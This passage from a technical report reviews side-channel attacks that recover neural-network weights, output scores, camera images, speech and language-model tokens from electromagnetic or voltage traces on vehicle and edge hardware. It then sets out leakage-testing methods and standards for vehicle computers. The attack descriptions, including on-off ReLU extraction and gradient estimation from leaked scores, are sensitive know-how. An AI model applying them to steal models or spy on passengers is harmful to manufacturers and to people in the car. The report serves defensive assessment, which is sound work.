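All these estimates assume that the attack works in deep layers as it does in the first. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues expected that the number of traces needed would not increase with depth, at least for 16-bit weights. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) tested this and reached the opposite conclusion. Peter Horvath, Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom worked on both papers and on Kraken, so the most detailed criticism of these attacks comes partly from the researchers who developed them.

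Qaiss and colleagues used simulated traces that gave the attacker the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance for every multiplication. Real measurements cannot be more precise, so an attack that fails on these traces should also fail on a real chip that leaks in the same way. The standard attack on AES, a widely used cipher, needs fewer than ten such traces to recover the whole key. But 150,000 traces were not enough to recover the exact value of every weight in a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

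One cause is rounding. The simulated networks used 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are spaced further apart as they get larger. Between 8 and 16, the gap is about 0.0078. With a previous sum of 8, an input of 1 and a weight of 0.5, the new sum is 8.5. With the next larger weight the format can represent, about 0.5005, the exact sum would be about 8.5005, which the chip rounds to 8.5. Both weights leave the same number in the register, so the trace cannot reveal which one the chip used. Qaiss and colleagues call this a collision.

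Partial sums tend to grow as the chip adds more products, so collisions become more frequent towards the end of a filter. For the second weight in a filter, the true value and its neighbour gave the same sum in about half of the traces, and for the last weights in the largest filters, this happened in almost all traces. When there is no noise, one collision-free trace can be enough to separate two guesses, but the attacker may need a great many traces to find one.

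The other cause is that the data vary less as they pass through the network. Correlation analysis needs inputs that differ from trace to trace, because a constant signal correlates with nothing. A cipher scrambles its data until they look random, but a classifier gradually discards whatever it doesn't need to tell its classes apart. In deep layers, many inputs are zero for almost every image, and others take only a few different values.

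The choice of weights and inputs also affects how many layers an attacker can recover. BarraCUDA used random weights and random inputs, as is common in cryptography. When Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attack on random weights, the network's values either exceeded the largest 16-bit value or shrank towards zero, and recovery failed completely from the fourth or fifth layer. The attack reached deeper layers in the trained network, especially when the inputs were ordinary photographs instead of random pixels. An attacker with a car has plenty of suitable images but must know the exact values that enter the network.

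Photographs alone were not enough for larger networks. A convolution uses each weight at many positions in the image, and BarraCUDA examined only one of them. Qaiss and colleagues chose, for each weight, the position where its inputs varied most. With 40,000 traces, the attack produced a working copy of VGG-11, a network with 11 layers and 9.7 million weights, but it failed without this choice of positions.

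### Exact weights and working copies

Someone stealing a cipher key needs every bit, because a key with one wrong bit is useless. Someone stealing a neural network can usually accept small errors. In the simulations, this reduced the number of traces enormously:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces for a copy with the original's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 5,000 |
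| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | More than 200,000 |

These figures are for traces that reveal the Hamming distance. When the traces revealed the Hamming weight instead, the attack on the small classifier needed 20,000 traces rather than 5,000. The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer even with 200,000 traces, and its computing time cost more than $5,000.

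Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Three networks are little evidence for this, particularly as the attack on the third failed. Within VGG-11, the second layer needed 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000, which fits their conclusion. But the complete network needed only 20,000, so growth slowed in the later layers. The comparison between VGG-11 and ResNet-18 is still good evidence that depth matters more than size, since the two have a similar number of weights.

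Errors can spread from layer to layer, but small ones often disappear. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding removed the difference from more than 80% of the partial sums within a few steps. ReLU also removes an error when both the correct value and the wrong one are negative. Convolutions and pooling spread errors, since each output depends on several inputs, any of which may be wrong.

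Getting a weight's sign wrong is a more serious error than getting its size slightly wrong. If all inputs to a filter are positive or zero, reversing the signs of all its weights barely changes the predicted signal. In the last layer of the small classifier, such a reversal made the copy consistently get one class wrong. The attacker could detect the mistake with a few labelled images and correct it by switching the signs back. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, the problem affects most layers, but the attacker can detect a reversed filter because it noticeably weakens the next layer's correlations.

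The approximate copies were also good enough for designing adversarial examples. When the copy of the small classifier was made from 5,000 traces, images that misled it also misled the original about as often as images designed with the original's true weights. An approximate copy is therefore nearly as useful as an exact one to an attacker designing stickers to mislead a car.

Even an incomplete extraction is useful to an attacker, who can keep the layers that came out well, reset the others and train them on new data. In tests on all three networks, each additional recovered layer reduced the training data needed to reach almost the original accuracy. A rival carmaker could use its own recordings for this training, as it could with the partly damaged weights from a cold-boot attack.

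### A copy of GoogleNet from simulated traces

An older study seems to show that extracting a full-sized network is already possible. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes an extracted copy of GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. The copy identified 61.36% of test images correctly, compared with 62.36% for the original. OpenVINO is a toolkit, originally for Intel hardware, that prepares networks for small devices. The network in this study used 8-bit weights.

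Jap and colleagues ran preliminary tests on several boards to see how strongly individual bits affect the signal, then simulated all the traces used in the attack. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone can extract GoogleNet from a real device, though a reader of the paper's summary might assume it does.

The simulations do show how much depends on the rule for predicting the signal. The Hamming weight counts every bit equally, but on a real chip one bit may affect the signal more than another. Jap and colleagues gave each bit its own strength and compared three cases:

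| Differences between bits | Attacker's prediction | Single weights recovered exactly | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 61.36% |
| Large | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 0.10% |
| Large | True strength of each bit | 46.7% | 59.29% |

In the third case, the attack got more than half of the weights slightly wrong, but the copy still worked. In the second case, the copy did no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories, probably because the average error in its biases was about 26,000, compared with none in the third case. An attacker would therefore want to study an identical device first.

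The noise in these simulations had a standard deviation of about 0.7 bits, far less than on a GPU. Jap and colleagues also do not report how errors in early layers affected later ones.

### Adding realistic noise

Qaiss and colleagues repeated their attack on the small classifier with added noise. Without the noise, the attacker needed 5,000 traces to make a working copy. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits raised that to about 200,000, and 8 bits raised it to about 400,000. With 16 bits, 800,000 traces were not enough.

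They then estimated the noise in the BarraCUDA measurements. They could not read it directly from the published data, so they simulated the attack and increased the noise until the success rate matched that of the real attack. This gave a standard deviation of about 850 bits, roughly 1,200 times the noise in the GoogleNet simulations.

This comparison favored the attacker. The weights were random, and the simulated attacker knew the true values of all earlier weights, as in BarraCUDA, so one mistake could not cause another. With 12.24 million traces, the attacker recovered 85.8% of the first layer's weights exactly and 76.4% of the second's. Qaiss and colleagues then switched to a trained EfficientNet and realistic images, and made the attacker rely on the weights it had recovered itself. The share recovered exactly fell to 33.9% of the 864 weights in the first layer and 1.74% (5 of 288)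 in the second.

Some of the wrong weights in the first layer may be close to the true ones. The Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number varies by about 2 bits, so with this much noise the right guess should correlate at about 0.0024, compared with about 0.0003 for chance correlations after 12.24 million traces. The attack should therefore rule out most unrelated guesses and have trouble mainly with those close to the true weight. This does not solve the problem in the second layer, where almost no weights were exactly right and the attacker would need reasonably good values to continue.

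The estimate of 850 bits applies to one attack, which predicted one thread's calculations at a time. Kraken's method of adding up 16 results gets more signal from the same chip, and a better probe or a quieter board might help further. Qaiss and colleagues doubt that such gradual improvements will be enough to extract a full model and expect an attacker to need a new technique.

Qaiss and colleagues mention a 2026 attack by Coqueret and colleagues that works on smaller networks without correlation analysis. The electromagnetic signal reveals only whether each ReLU lets its input through, and the attacker calculates the weights from many such observations.

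### From simulations to a vehicle's network

The simulations used 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer networks. Many networks in cars use INT8. On the Orin Nano, the GPU adds INT8 products in a 32-bit integer register without rounding, so the collisions described above would not occur. Each INT8 weight also has only 256 possible values.

Inputs to deep layers should still lack variety, since the network still discards information and ReLU still produces zeros. Quantisation may reduce the variety further by leaving fewer different inputs. On NVIDIA's chips, attackers face the additional obstacle of having to guess four or more weights at once. Only a measured attack on a trained integer network could show whether such networks are easier or harder to extract overall.

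The simulations also leave out secure boot, undocumented accelerators and other networks running at the same time. In a car, all three make it harder to recover a network's weights as well as its architecture.

In the risk assessment of the imaginary vehicle computer, making an approximate copy from electromagnetic traces received 23 points, or low feasibility, assuming it would take less than six months. The evidence does not support such a short time for a network with many layers. Allowing up to three years raises the total to 29, or very low feasibility, the same rating as for recovering exact weights. The score of 23 remains reasonable if the rival only wants the first layers or a small set of private additions to a public model.

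## How hardware reveals activations, output scores and inputs

Correlation analysis recovers weights one at a time, which takes too many traces in a deep network. An attacker may be able to work from observing only whether each unit in a layer is on or off. Other attacks recover the network's output scores, or its image or speech input, rather than its weights.

### Calculating weights from an on–off signal

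A unit is the part of a layer that calculates one output. With ReLU, a unit is on when its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. Take a unit with two inputs, weights of 2 and −4 and a bias of 1. It computes

ReLU(2x₁ − 4x₂ + 1).

Suppose the attacker knows none of these three numbers but can choose the inputs and see whether the unit changes state. With x₂ held at 0.4, the unit is off at x₁ = 0 and on at x₁ = 1. It is also on at 0.5, so the switching point is between 0 and 0.5. It is off at 0.25, so the switching point is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each test halves the interval, so 20 tests locate the switching point, 0.3, to within about a millionth. Repeating the search with x₂ = 0.6 gives a switching point of 0.7.

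The weighted sum is zero at a switching point. If r is the second weight divided by the first, and c is the bias divided by the first weight, then

0.3 + 0.4r + c = 0
0.7 + 0.6r + c = 0.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4 + 0.2r = 0, so r = −2 and c = 0.5. The two weights and the bias are therefore in the proportion 1 : −2 : 0.5. The true values fit, but so do 6, −12 and 3, because multiplying all three by the same factor does not move the switching points.

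The attacker needs the sign of this factor but not its size. A unit with −1, 2 and −0.5 has the same switching points as the original but is on wherever the original is off. If the copied unit has the right sign but puts out half as much as the original, the attacker will calculate weights twice as large for the next layer, and the two errors cancel.

### Extraction without measuring the hardware

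Researchers first found switching points by mathematics alone. As an input changes steadily, the output of a ReLU network follows a straight line until some unit switches, and then the slope changes. Precise output scores therefore reveal the switching points. *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2020 attack that used this method to recover all 1,110 parameters of a small network. The attack needed about 228,000 queries (runs on inputs the attacker chose) and recovered every parameter to within seven billionths of its true value.

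A change in slope doesn't show which unit switched, and rounding the scores can hide the change. Qaiss and colleagues note that these attacks typically need 64-bit numbers and fairly small or simple networks, and do not apply to the 16-bit convolutional networks they studied.

Newer versions need only the network's final decision, such as "dog" or "car", but they have trouble with units that almost never switch. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single unit that is almost always on can stop the extraction, and that finding an input that switches it becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Normal Alignment* (2026) reports a way to recover every unit's sign exactly without trying all combinations, but the attacker still has to find the switching points.

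### Splitting a deep network at each ReLU

Coqueret and colleagues used electromagnetic traces, which show the state of a particular unit, so the attacker can treat each layer as a separate set of equations. Their method also works for convolutions and pooling, where the earlier mathematical attacks had failed. Qaiss and colleagues cite this attack with the year 2026.

The target was a microcontroller running networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its software calculates ReLU by turning a number's sign into a mask of 32 ones or 32 zeros, which either keeps the number or sets it to zero. This takes the same time either way, so researchers had recommended it as a defence against timing attacks. But the two masks differ in every bit, so they produce clearly different electromagnetic signals.

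The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker records traces for random inputs, and a clustering program sorts them into two groups, one for each state. The attacker does not need a second device to practise on. They then search for switching points by repeated halving, as in the example.
2. The attacker solves the resulting equations for the proportions of each unit's weights.
3. The attacker compares traces from different units to find which groups represent the same state. This leaves two possibilities for the whole layer instead of two for every unit. The wrong one produces equations for the next layer that do not fit.

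The attacker has to know the architecture, and needs physical access and unlimited queries, but sees only the network's final decision. Coqueret and colleagues tested several networks. The two main ones sorted small colour photographs into ten categories:

| | Fully connected network | Shortened MobileNetV1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,721,802 | 5,234 |
| Layers with weights | 4 | 12 |
| Queries | 67 million | 456,000 |
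| Accuracy of the original | 54.3% | 59.7% |
| Accuracy of the copy | 54.0% | 59.2% |
| Fidelity (share of images where copy and original agree) | 93.2% | 88.4% |
| Adversarial images for the copy that also misled the original | 96.7% | 95.8% |

For comparison, a new MobileNet trained on the same queries and the original model's outputs reached only 19.6% accuracy, largely because the queries were random patterns rather than photographs. A rival carmaker with its own road recordings would do better, even without a side channel.

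Most of the disagreement between the copy and the original came from the last layer. This layer has no ReLU and therefore no switching points, so Coqueret and colleagues had to train it on the recorded outputs. When they replaced the MobileNet copy's last layer with the original's, fidelity rose to 99.56%.

The results in the table also assume that a single trace always reveals a unit's state correctly, but in the measurements it did so only 85.9% of the time. Taking a majority vote over 13 traces would raise this to more than 99.9%, but the larger network would then need about 870 million recordings, or 11 months at 30 images per second. Even an error rate of 0.1% would leave some 67,000 wrong answers among 67 million queries, and one wrong answer can misdirect a search. The small MobileNet would need just over two days of recording at the same rate, so the method looks practical for a network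 of that size on a microcontroller.

Deeper layers are harder to copy here too. The largest weight error in the MobileNet copy grew from about 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the eleventh, because each layer's equations depend on the outputs calculated for the previous layer. Units that rarely switch between on and off also become more common in deeper layers. If a unit is always off, Coqueret and colleagues set its output to zero. If it is always on, they leave out its ReLU and solve for its weights together with those of the next layer. In the fourth layer of one test network, these special cases took about eight times as many queries as ordinary units.

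### What would change on a vehicle computer

The method needs only the sign of a finished sum, so it avoids the rounding problem that Qaiss and colleagues found in correlation analysis. Low precision causes a different problem. Camera pixels usually have 256 brightness levels, so an attacker could not place an input exactly at a switching point. In the example with two inputs, steps of 1/255 would leave the ratio r between −1.98 and −2.02. That is close enough for a single unit with two inputs, but a real unit may have hundreds or thousands of inputs, and the errors in all its equations combine. Coqueret and colleagues tested 32-bit and 64-bit floating-point numbers, not the INT8 that many cars use.

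A GPU or NPU also processes many units at once, so one moment in the trace contains the states of all of them. The compiler may merge ReLU with the preceding convolution, and the hardware may not use a mask at all. Instead of ReLU, many transformers use smooth functions that have no sharp switching point to find. An attacker would also have to feed millions of artificial images into the computer. The study is good evidence that a small ReLU network on a simple automotive controller needs protection, but weak evidence that anyone could extract a driving network from Tesla's or XPeng's chips this way.

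### Reading the output scores

An attacker who only wants to mislead a network can manage without its weights if they can see its scores. Suppose a network gives "stop sign" a score of 4.00, and making one pixel brighter by 0.01 lowers this to 3.98. The gradient for that pixel is then approximately

(3.98 − 4.00) / 0.01 = −2,

so brightening the pixel further should lower the score more. The decision remains "stop sign" both times. A device that reports only decisions would therefore hide this information.

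In 2023, researchers described an attack that gets around this by recovering the scores from electromagnetic signals and using them to estimate gradients and calculate adversarial examples. The method does not depend on a particular architecture. It also requires recovering far fewer values than weight extraction does, since a classifier with ten categories has only ten scores.

To exploit this in a car, an attacker would have to feed their own images into the vehicle computer, find the moment when it calculates the scores, and measure them precisely enough to notice small changes. The researchers who misled a Tesla in 2019 read the scores with administrator rights. Secure boot is supposed to prevent that access, but a side channel could reveal the scores without it. The attacker would still need many images. Estimating one gradient by testing each pixel of a 1,280 by 960 image separately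 takes more than 11 hours at 30 images per second, even if one trace per image is enough. If each reading has to be averaged over 100 traces, it takes 47 days. Testing patterns that cover many pixels, as the 2019 team did, would shorten this considerably.

The outputs of a detection network are also harder to read than those of a classifier, because the network produces scores and positions for many possible objects in each image. An attacker may find it easier to design the misleading object on a public network.

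### Recovering images and spoken words

Activations also depend on what a camera or microphone picked up, so side-channel attacks can threaten the privacy of people in the car. *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators* (Meyers, 2026) presents two such attacks, which Meyers and colleagues developed against networks running on FPGAs. The attacker's circuits shared the chip with the network and measured small changes in the chip's supply voltage.

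To recover images, the researchers recorded voltage traces for known pictures on one board and trained a second neural network to turn the traces back into pictures. They then used it on another board. The audio attack worked in a similar way but recovered spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time and which software can turn back into sound. To measure success, they had a classifier identify the recovered images or words:

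| Input | Board | Recovered inputs identified correctly | Original inputs identified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | PYNQ-Z1 | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | PYNQ-Z1 | 65.0% | 88.0% |
| Handwritten digits | ZCU104, a larger chip | 55.1% | 98.9% |
| Spoken words | PYNQ-Z2 | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| Spoken words | ZCU104 | 62.7% | 92.2% |

The audio figures are for single recordings, so an attacker would not need the speaker to repeat a word. On the PYNQ-Z1, the attack still recovered digits at 0 °C and 70 °C. It also worked after the researchers retrained the target network with different weights, with about 93% of the recovered digits identified correctly. Changing the weights in an update would therefore not necessarily stop this kind of attack.

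The inputs were simple, however. The pictures had 28 by 28 pixels, while a one-megapixel cabin camera would produce almost 1,300 times as many. Each audio clip lasted one second and contained one of 35 words. When the researchers left five words out of the attack's training data, the average success rate over all 35 was 74.4%. The rate for those five was probably much lower, because the average includes the 30 words used in training. An attack on networks that processed raw sound waves instead of spectrograms reached 35.8% at best.

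The form of access differs even more. Meyers had in mind cloud servers that rent parts of one FPGA to several customers. The main driving chips from Tesla, NVIDIA and XPeng are not FPGAs, and a passenger's phone or an app cannot add a voltage sensor to them. The results are more relevant to a car that uses an FPGA to process camera or microphone data, especially if the chip also runs another supplier's circuits.

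### Words from a language model

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) ran the small language model Llama 3.2 1B on the main processor of a Raspberry Pi 5 and held a magnetic probe against the underside of the board, below the chip.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, it first produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. This model's hidden state has 2,048 numbers. The last layer multiplies them by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

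z = Wh.

This multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds and produced a signal that varied with the token. Alhalawani and colleagues made the model write 50 words related to health or privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression", and recorded 2,415 traces of each. A classifier trained on most of these traces identified the correct word for 97.2% of the rest. With only 250 training traces per word, its accuracy was 89.0%.

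To look beyond a fixed list, they trained another network to estimate h from the trace. Because the model's weights are public, they could then calculate z and rank the whole vocabulary. The correct token ranked first in 94.3% of traces for words used in training. For 25 new words, the best version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of traces, but never in the top five. An attacker could often use these rankings to guess the subject of a conversation, but could not read it word for word.

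The hidden state also contains information about the user's request. Another network reconstructed requests from the estimated states and got the key word right in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. Every request told the model to say "hello" and one of the known words, so the test was much easier than recovering an ordinary question. The result is somewhat stronger because the reconstruction network had not seen that exact wording before.

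Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's clock speed and used an electrical signal from the board to mark the start of the calculation. They expect an attacker could align the traces without this signal. The training and test traces came from the same collection, so the success rates do not measure how well the attack would transfer to someone else's device. They did not test a GPU, which they expect to be harder to attack because it runs faster and does more work in parallel.

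When a voice assistant runs in a data centre, the car's hardware never performs this calculation. An onboard cockpit model, like the one in XPeng's G7, could leak in a similar way, but it runs on an accelerator rather than a Raspberry Pi's processor. It is also harder for an attacker to calculate z from an estimated h if the carmaker keeps the model's weights secret.

It is also doubtful that anyone would spy on passengers this way, because a person who can open the dashboard and fix a probe to the computer can hide a microphone there instead, for much less money and with better results. The risk would be more serious if software could take suitable measurements through sensors already in the chip, because an intruder could then listen without touching the car. A manufacturer should include that case in its risk assessment as a threat to privacy.

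## Testing a vehicle computer for leakage

Published attacks on microcontrollers and Jetson boards show that neural-network hardware can leak, but an assessor has to measure how much a particular vehicle computer leaks. Trying every known attack requires a specialist, who has to test again whenever someone invents a new one. It takes less work to check whether the signal depends on the secret at all.

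The best-established method is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), first presented at a workshop of NIST, the US standards institute, in 2011. Its inventors, Goodwill, Jun and colleagues (2015), in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, designed it for chips that encrypt data. For a neural network, the assessor would proceed as follows:

1. Define the secret.
2. Choose the attacker's access.
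3. Prepare a test network.
4. Record one group of traces with a fixed value and another with random values.
5. Test whether the two groups differ.
6. Judge whether an attacker could exploit the difference.

### The secret and the attacker's access

The assessor varies the weights between the two groups to test whether weights leak, or the cabin camera's images to test whether images leak. The architecture rarely needs a statistical test, because networks with different layers usually produce traces of visibly different length and shape.

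The assessor should place the probe where an attacker could place one. A car's owner can remove the heatsink and hold a probe against the chip, so measuring from outside the closed case would be too lenient. The assessor should also state whether the test assumes that the attacker knows the inputs, the architecture and the accelerator's hardware design. Horváth and colleagues list these three as the knowledge used in attacks on weights.

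Access also determines how many traces to record. If a chip limits how often anyone can use one key, Goodwill and colleagues stop recording at that limit. Otherwise they record for a set time, at least three hours for a moderate level of security. A driving network has no such limit, and a rival can record for weeks.

The assessor needs more control over the computer than an attacker would have. Goodwill and colleagues expect the manufacturer to supply a device that accepts test data but is otherwise identical to the product, along with documents describing its countermeasures. For a vehicle computer, this means an unlocked board that can load test weights and preferably sends an electrical signal at the start of each inference, which makes the traces easier to align.

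### Preparing the test network

The best network to test is the exact compiled file that the car runs. NVIDIA's TensorRT compiler times several routines and keeps the fastest. Horvath and colleagues note in BarraCUDA that details such as the order of additions can change with the layer's channels, the number format and the GPU. A small substitute network may therefore run code that the car never uses.

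The network should have trained weights and process real road images, since both affected how many layers Qaiss and colleagues could recover in their simulations. Random weights are useful for locating a leak but not for estimating how much of the real network an attacker could copy.

Clock speed and supply voltage should match the finished product. A faster clock leaves fewer measurements per calculation, and a different voltage changes the strength of the signal. Horvath and colleagues used a faster clock for Kraken than for BarraCUDA, so even results from the same type of board are hard to compare. If software in the car can lower the clock speed, the assessor should also test the lowest setting, because an attacker might choose it. The assessor should make one set of recordings with the car's other networks running as they do on the road, and another with them off in case an attacker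 can disable them.

### Fixed and random inputs or weights

In a test with fixed and random inputs, the assessor keeps the weights the same and records two groups of traces, one while the network processes the same image repeatedly and the other while it processes a different image each time. If the groups differ, the signal depends on the image. Correlation analysis needs this dependence, but the dependence does not prove that the weights leak, because the chip may only be copying pixels into memory, and an attacker who chose the image already knows them. In their test of the cipher AES, Goodwill and colleagues count only differences in the middle third of the calculation, away from the known input and output. For a neural network, the assessor can report the results for each layer separately.

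In a test with fixed and random weights, the images stay the same and one weight changes. For BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues set all the other weights to zero. The target weight had the same value throughout one group of traces and a new random value for each trace in the other. Zeroing the other weights makes a weak signal easier to find, but no real network has only one nonzero weight, so an assessor should repeat the test with trained values for the rest.

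Any other difference between the groups can spoil the comparison. With TensorRT, changing a weight requires a new session on the GPU, while the fixed group can keep using the same one. The assessor should restart the session in both groups, or the test may detect the restart instead of the weight. Horvath and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by confirming that the signal also correlated with the predicted values for a few weights.

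Temperature can have the same effect. If the assessor records all the fixed traces in the morning and all the random ones in the afternoon, the groups may differ only because the laboratory has warmed up. Goodwill and colleagues recommend interleaving the two groups.

### Welch's t-test

For each point in time, the assessor calculates the average signal of both groups and divides the difference by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

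t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂).

Here x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. The usual threshold is ±4.5. At a single point without leakage, the statistic exceeds this threshold by chance about once in 147,000 tests.

If both groups have n traces and the same standard deviation, and their true averages differ by d standard deviations, the expected result is

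t = d × √(n/2).

Suppose a weight shifts the average signal by 0.05 standard deviations. With 10,000 traces per group, t is about 0.05 × √5,000 = 3.5, and the device passes. With 20,000 traces per group, t is 0.05 × √10,000 = 5.0, and the same device fails. The recording times below assume 30 images per second:

| Traces per group | Time to record both groups | Expected t for a difference of 0.05 | Smallest difference found with 95% probability |
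|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 minutes | 3.5 | 0.087 |
| 20,000 | 22 minutes | 5.0 | 0.061 |
| 162,000 | 3 hours | 14.2 | 0.022 |
| 9 million | 1 week | 106 | 0.003 |

A pass means little unless the assessor states the number of traces. Short recordings miss weak leaks in particular. In trials by Goodwill and colleagues, an unprotected smart card failed after four minutes of recording, with a t-statistic of up to 74.9. An unprotected FPGA failed after 50 minutes. Its t-statistic reached 190 in the test that compared fixed and random inputs, but only about 5.2 and 5.5 in two tests that sorted the traces by the value of a single byte inside the cipher. A ten-minute recording would probably still have failed the FPGA but missed the two weaker leaks. A third device, which had countermeasures, passed after three hours.

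Results also vary between repetitions of the same test, typically by about 1 in either direction. In the example, a test with 10,000 traces per group would still exceed the threshold about 17% of the time, and a test with 20,000 would stay below it about 31% of the time.

### False alarms

The assessor tests every point in a trace. BarraCUDA's traces of the first layer on the Jetson Nano had 400,000 points each. Even if the device leaked nothing, two or three of those points would exceed the threshold on average.

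Goodwill and colleagues deal with this by running the test twice on separate traces. A device fails only if t exceeds the threshold at the same point and in the same direction both times. If the points are independent, the probability of a false failure over 400,000 points falls to about 1 in 100,000.

In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, a study of a standard for testing cryptographic chips, Whitnall and Oswald prefer to use all the traces in one test and raise the threshold. The Bonferroni correction raises it by dividing the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of points tested. For an overall risk of 5% and 400,000 points, the threshold rises to about 5.3. In the example, the expected t reaches 5.3 with about 22,500 traces per group, whereas two separate tests with a threshold of 4.5 would need about 32,400 in total per group. If the assessor tests 100 weights, there are 40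 million points and the threshold rises to about 6.1.

### Missed leakage

Even with plenty of traces, a test can miss a leak if the assessor uses an unsuitable probe, puts it in the wrong place or takes measurements too slowly. Horvath and colleagues found no GPU signal on the surface of the Jetson Orin Nano's chip with their usual probe. They did find one there with a probe for higher frequencies, and beside nearby capacitors with the usual probe. They also had to take at least 5 billion measurements per second. The minimum requirements of Goodwill and colleagues would allow as few as about 3.7 billion for a 920 MHz chip.

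A GPU's irregular scheduling can also spread leakage over several clock cycles. In Kraken, Horvath and colleagues averaged the signal over three to five cycles to recombine the leakage.

A poorly chosen fixed value can also hide a leak. Suppose the signal depends on the number of ones in a byte. A random byte has four ones on average, and the number 15 (00001111) has exactly four. A test that compares 15 with random bytes will show no difference in the averages, even though the chip leaks. The assessor should therefore try several fixed images or weights.

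The ordinary t-test also overlooks leakage that does not change the average signal. On a chip protected by masking, an attacker may have to combine the signal from two moments to learn anything. The assessor can do the same by combining pairs of points before running the test, though this requires many more comparisons. In *Leakage Assessment Methodology*, Schneider and Moradi (2015) describe cases where different forms of the t-test revealed leakage in supposedly secure designs.

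### From a difference to a recovered model

BarraCUDA needed about 30,000 traces to detect the first weight on the Jetson Nano, but up to 20 million to recover a weight. The attack had to choose among about 35,000 possible values while the inputs changed, whereas the test only had to distinguish a constant value from a changing one with everything else fixed.

Whitnall and Oswald warn that an attack on a specific weakness may need fewer traces than a general leakage test, because the attacker knows what to look for. The number of traces at which a device fails the test is therefore a poor estimate of how many an attack would need.

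To get a better estimate, the assessor can attack a few weights in an early, a middle and a late layer. Because the assessor knows the true weights, they can easily count how many traces the attack needs before the right value ranks first. In the first round, the assessor can use the correct values of all earlier weights. The second round should use only values recovered by the attack, because errors carry over from layer to layer. The recording time, equipment and knowledge required then go into the attack-potential rating.

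This step should include other attacks besides correlation analysis. Coqueret and colleagues copied small networks on a microcontroller using only a signal that shows whether each ReLU is on or off, even though such a signal may be of little use for ranking individual weights.

### Simulation before the chip exists

An assessor can measure a chip only after it has been made, when correcting its circuits requires making a new one. In *SystemC Model of Power Side-Channel Attacks Against AI Accelerators*, Nešković, Mulhem and colleagues (2023) therefore tested a software model of an accelerator. SystemC is a C++-based tool for modelling hardware early in design. Their model multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights in a grid of small processing elements, and estimates power use from the bits that switch in the arithmetic circuits and registers.

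Correlation analysis of the simulated traces narrowed a weight to a few candidates, such as 23, 46 and 92, which differ only by a bit shift. The researchers also simulated a template attack and added noise to see when the attacks stopped working. They compared the model with an industry-standard power estimate based on the accelerator's netlist, a list of its gates and connections.

A designer can use such a model to find which registers leak, compare two layouts of the arithmetic, or check whether a countermeasure works as intended. The model cannot replace measurements on the finished computer, because it covers only the power used for switching, its noise is assumed, and the netlist estimate is itself a simulation. The real signal also depends on the circuit board, the position of the probe, the software driver's scheduling and the other processors on the chip. A leak in the simulation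 is a good reason to change the design, but the finished computer can still leak when the simulation shows no leaks.

### ISO/IEC 17825 and the automotive rules

The closest international standard to this procedure is ISO/IEC 17825, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (current edition 2024). It covers timing, power and electromagnetic tests of hardware that handles cryptographic keys. Laboratories use it to check whether hardware meets the two highest of the four security levels in ISO/IEC 19790. According to Saarinen, a cryptographer at the security company PQShield, the US and Canadian scheme FIPS 140-3 was expected to adopt the same tests at its two highest levels.

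The standard does not cover a network's weights, but a carmaker can apply it to the encryption engine that decrypts them. Even then, it concentrates on attacks that do not combine several moments of a trace, and it does not cover leakage while keys travel across the chip's internal connections. ISO/IEC describes the achievable assurance as low to medium because the tester treats the device as a closed box.

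Whitnall and Oswald found serious faults in the 2016 edition. It accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm at every point, so even with the repeated test, a device without leaks was more likely than not to fail once its traces reached 600 points. For the lower of the two levels, it required only 10,000 traces, too few to reliably detect leaks that the researchers had exploited on ordinary chips. ISO/IEC has since revised the test methods, so these figures may not apply to the current edition.

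None of the three main automotive documents requires a leakage test for neural-network accelerators. UN Regulation No. 155 does not specifically address side channels, ISO/PAS 8800 leaves model theft to ISO/SAE 21434, and ISO/SAE 21434 leaves the choice of tests to the manufacturer. A carmaker that wants one should put it in the contract with its chip supplier and specify the number of traces, since the supplier could otherwise meet the requirement with 11 minutes of recording.

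### What a test report must contain

Whitnall and Oswald recommend that assessors disclose the risk of false alarms and missed leaks, the smallest difference the test could detect, and what it did not cover. For a vehicle computer, the report should contain:

- the secret, and the access and knowledge that the test assumes an attacker has
- the chip revision, software and compiler versions, and the fingerprint of the compiled network file
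- the clock speed, supply voltage, temperature and cooling, and which other programs were running
- the images and weights in each group, and the order of recording
- the type and position of the probe, its bandwidth and the sampling rate
- the number of traces per group, how many the assessor discarded and why, and how the assessor aligned and processed the rest
- the number of points and weights tested, the threshold, and any correction for multiple tests
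- the highest t for each layer, including layers that passed
- the smallest difference that the test would have found with a stated probability
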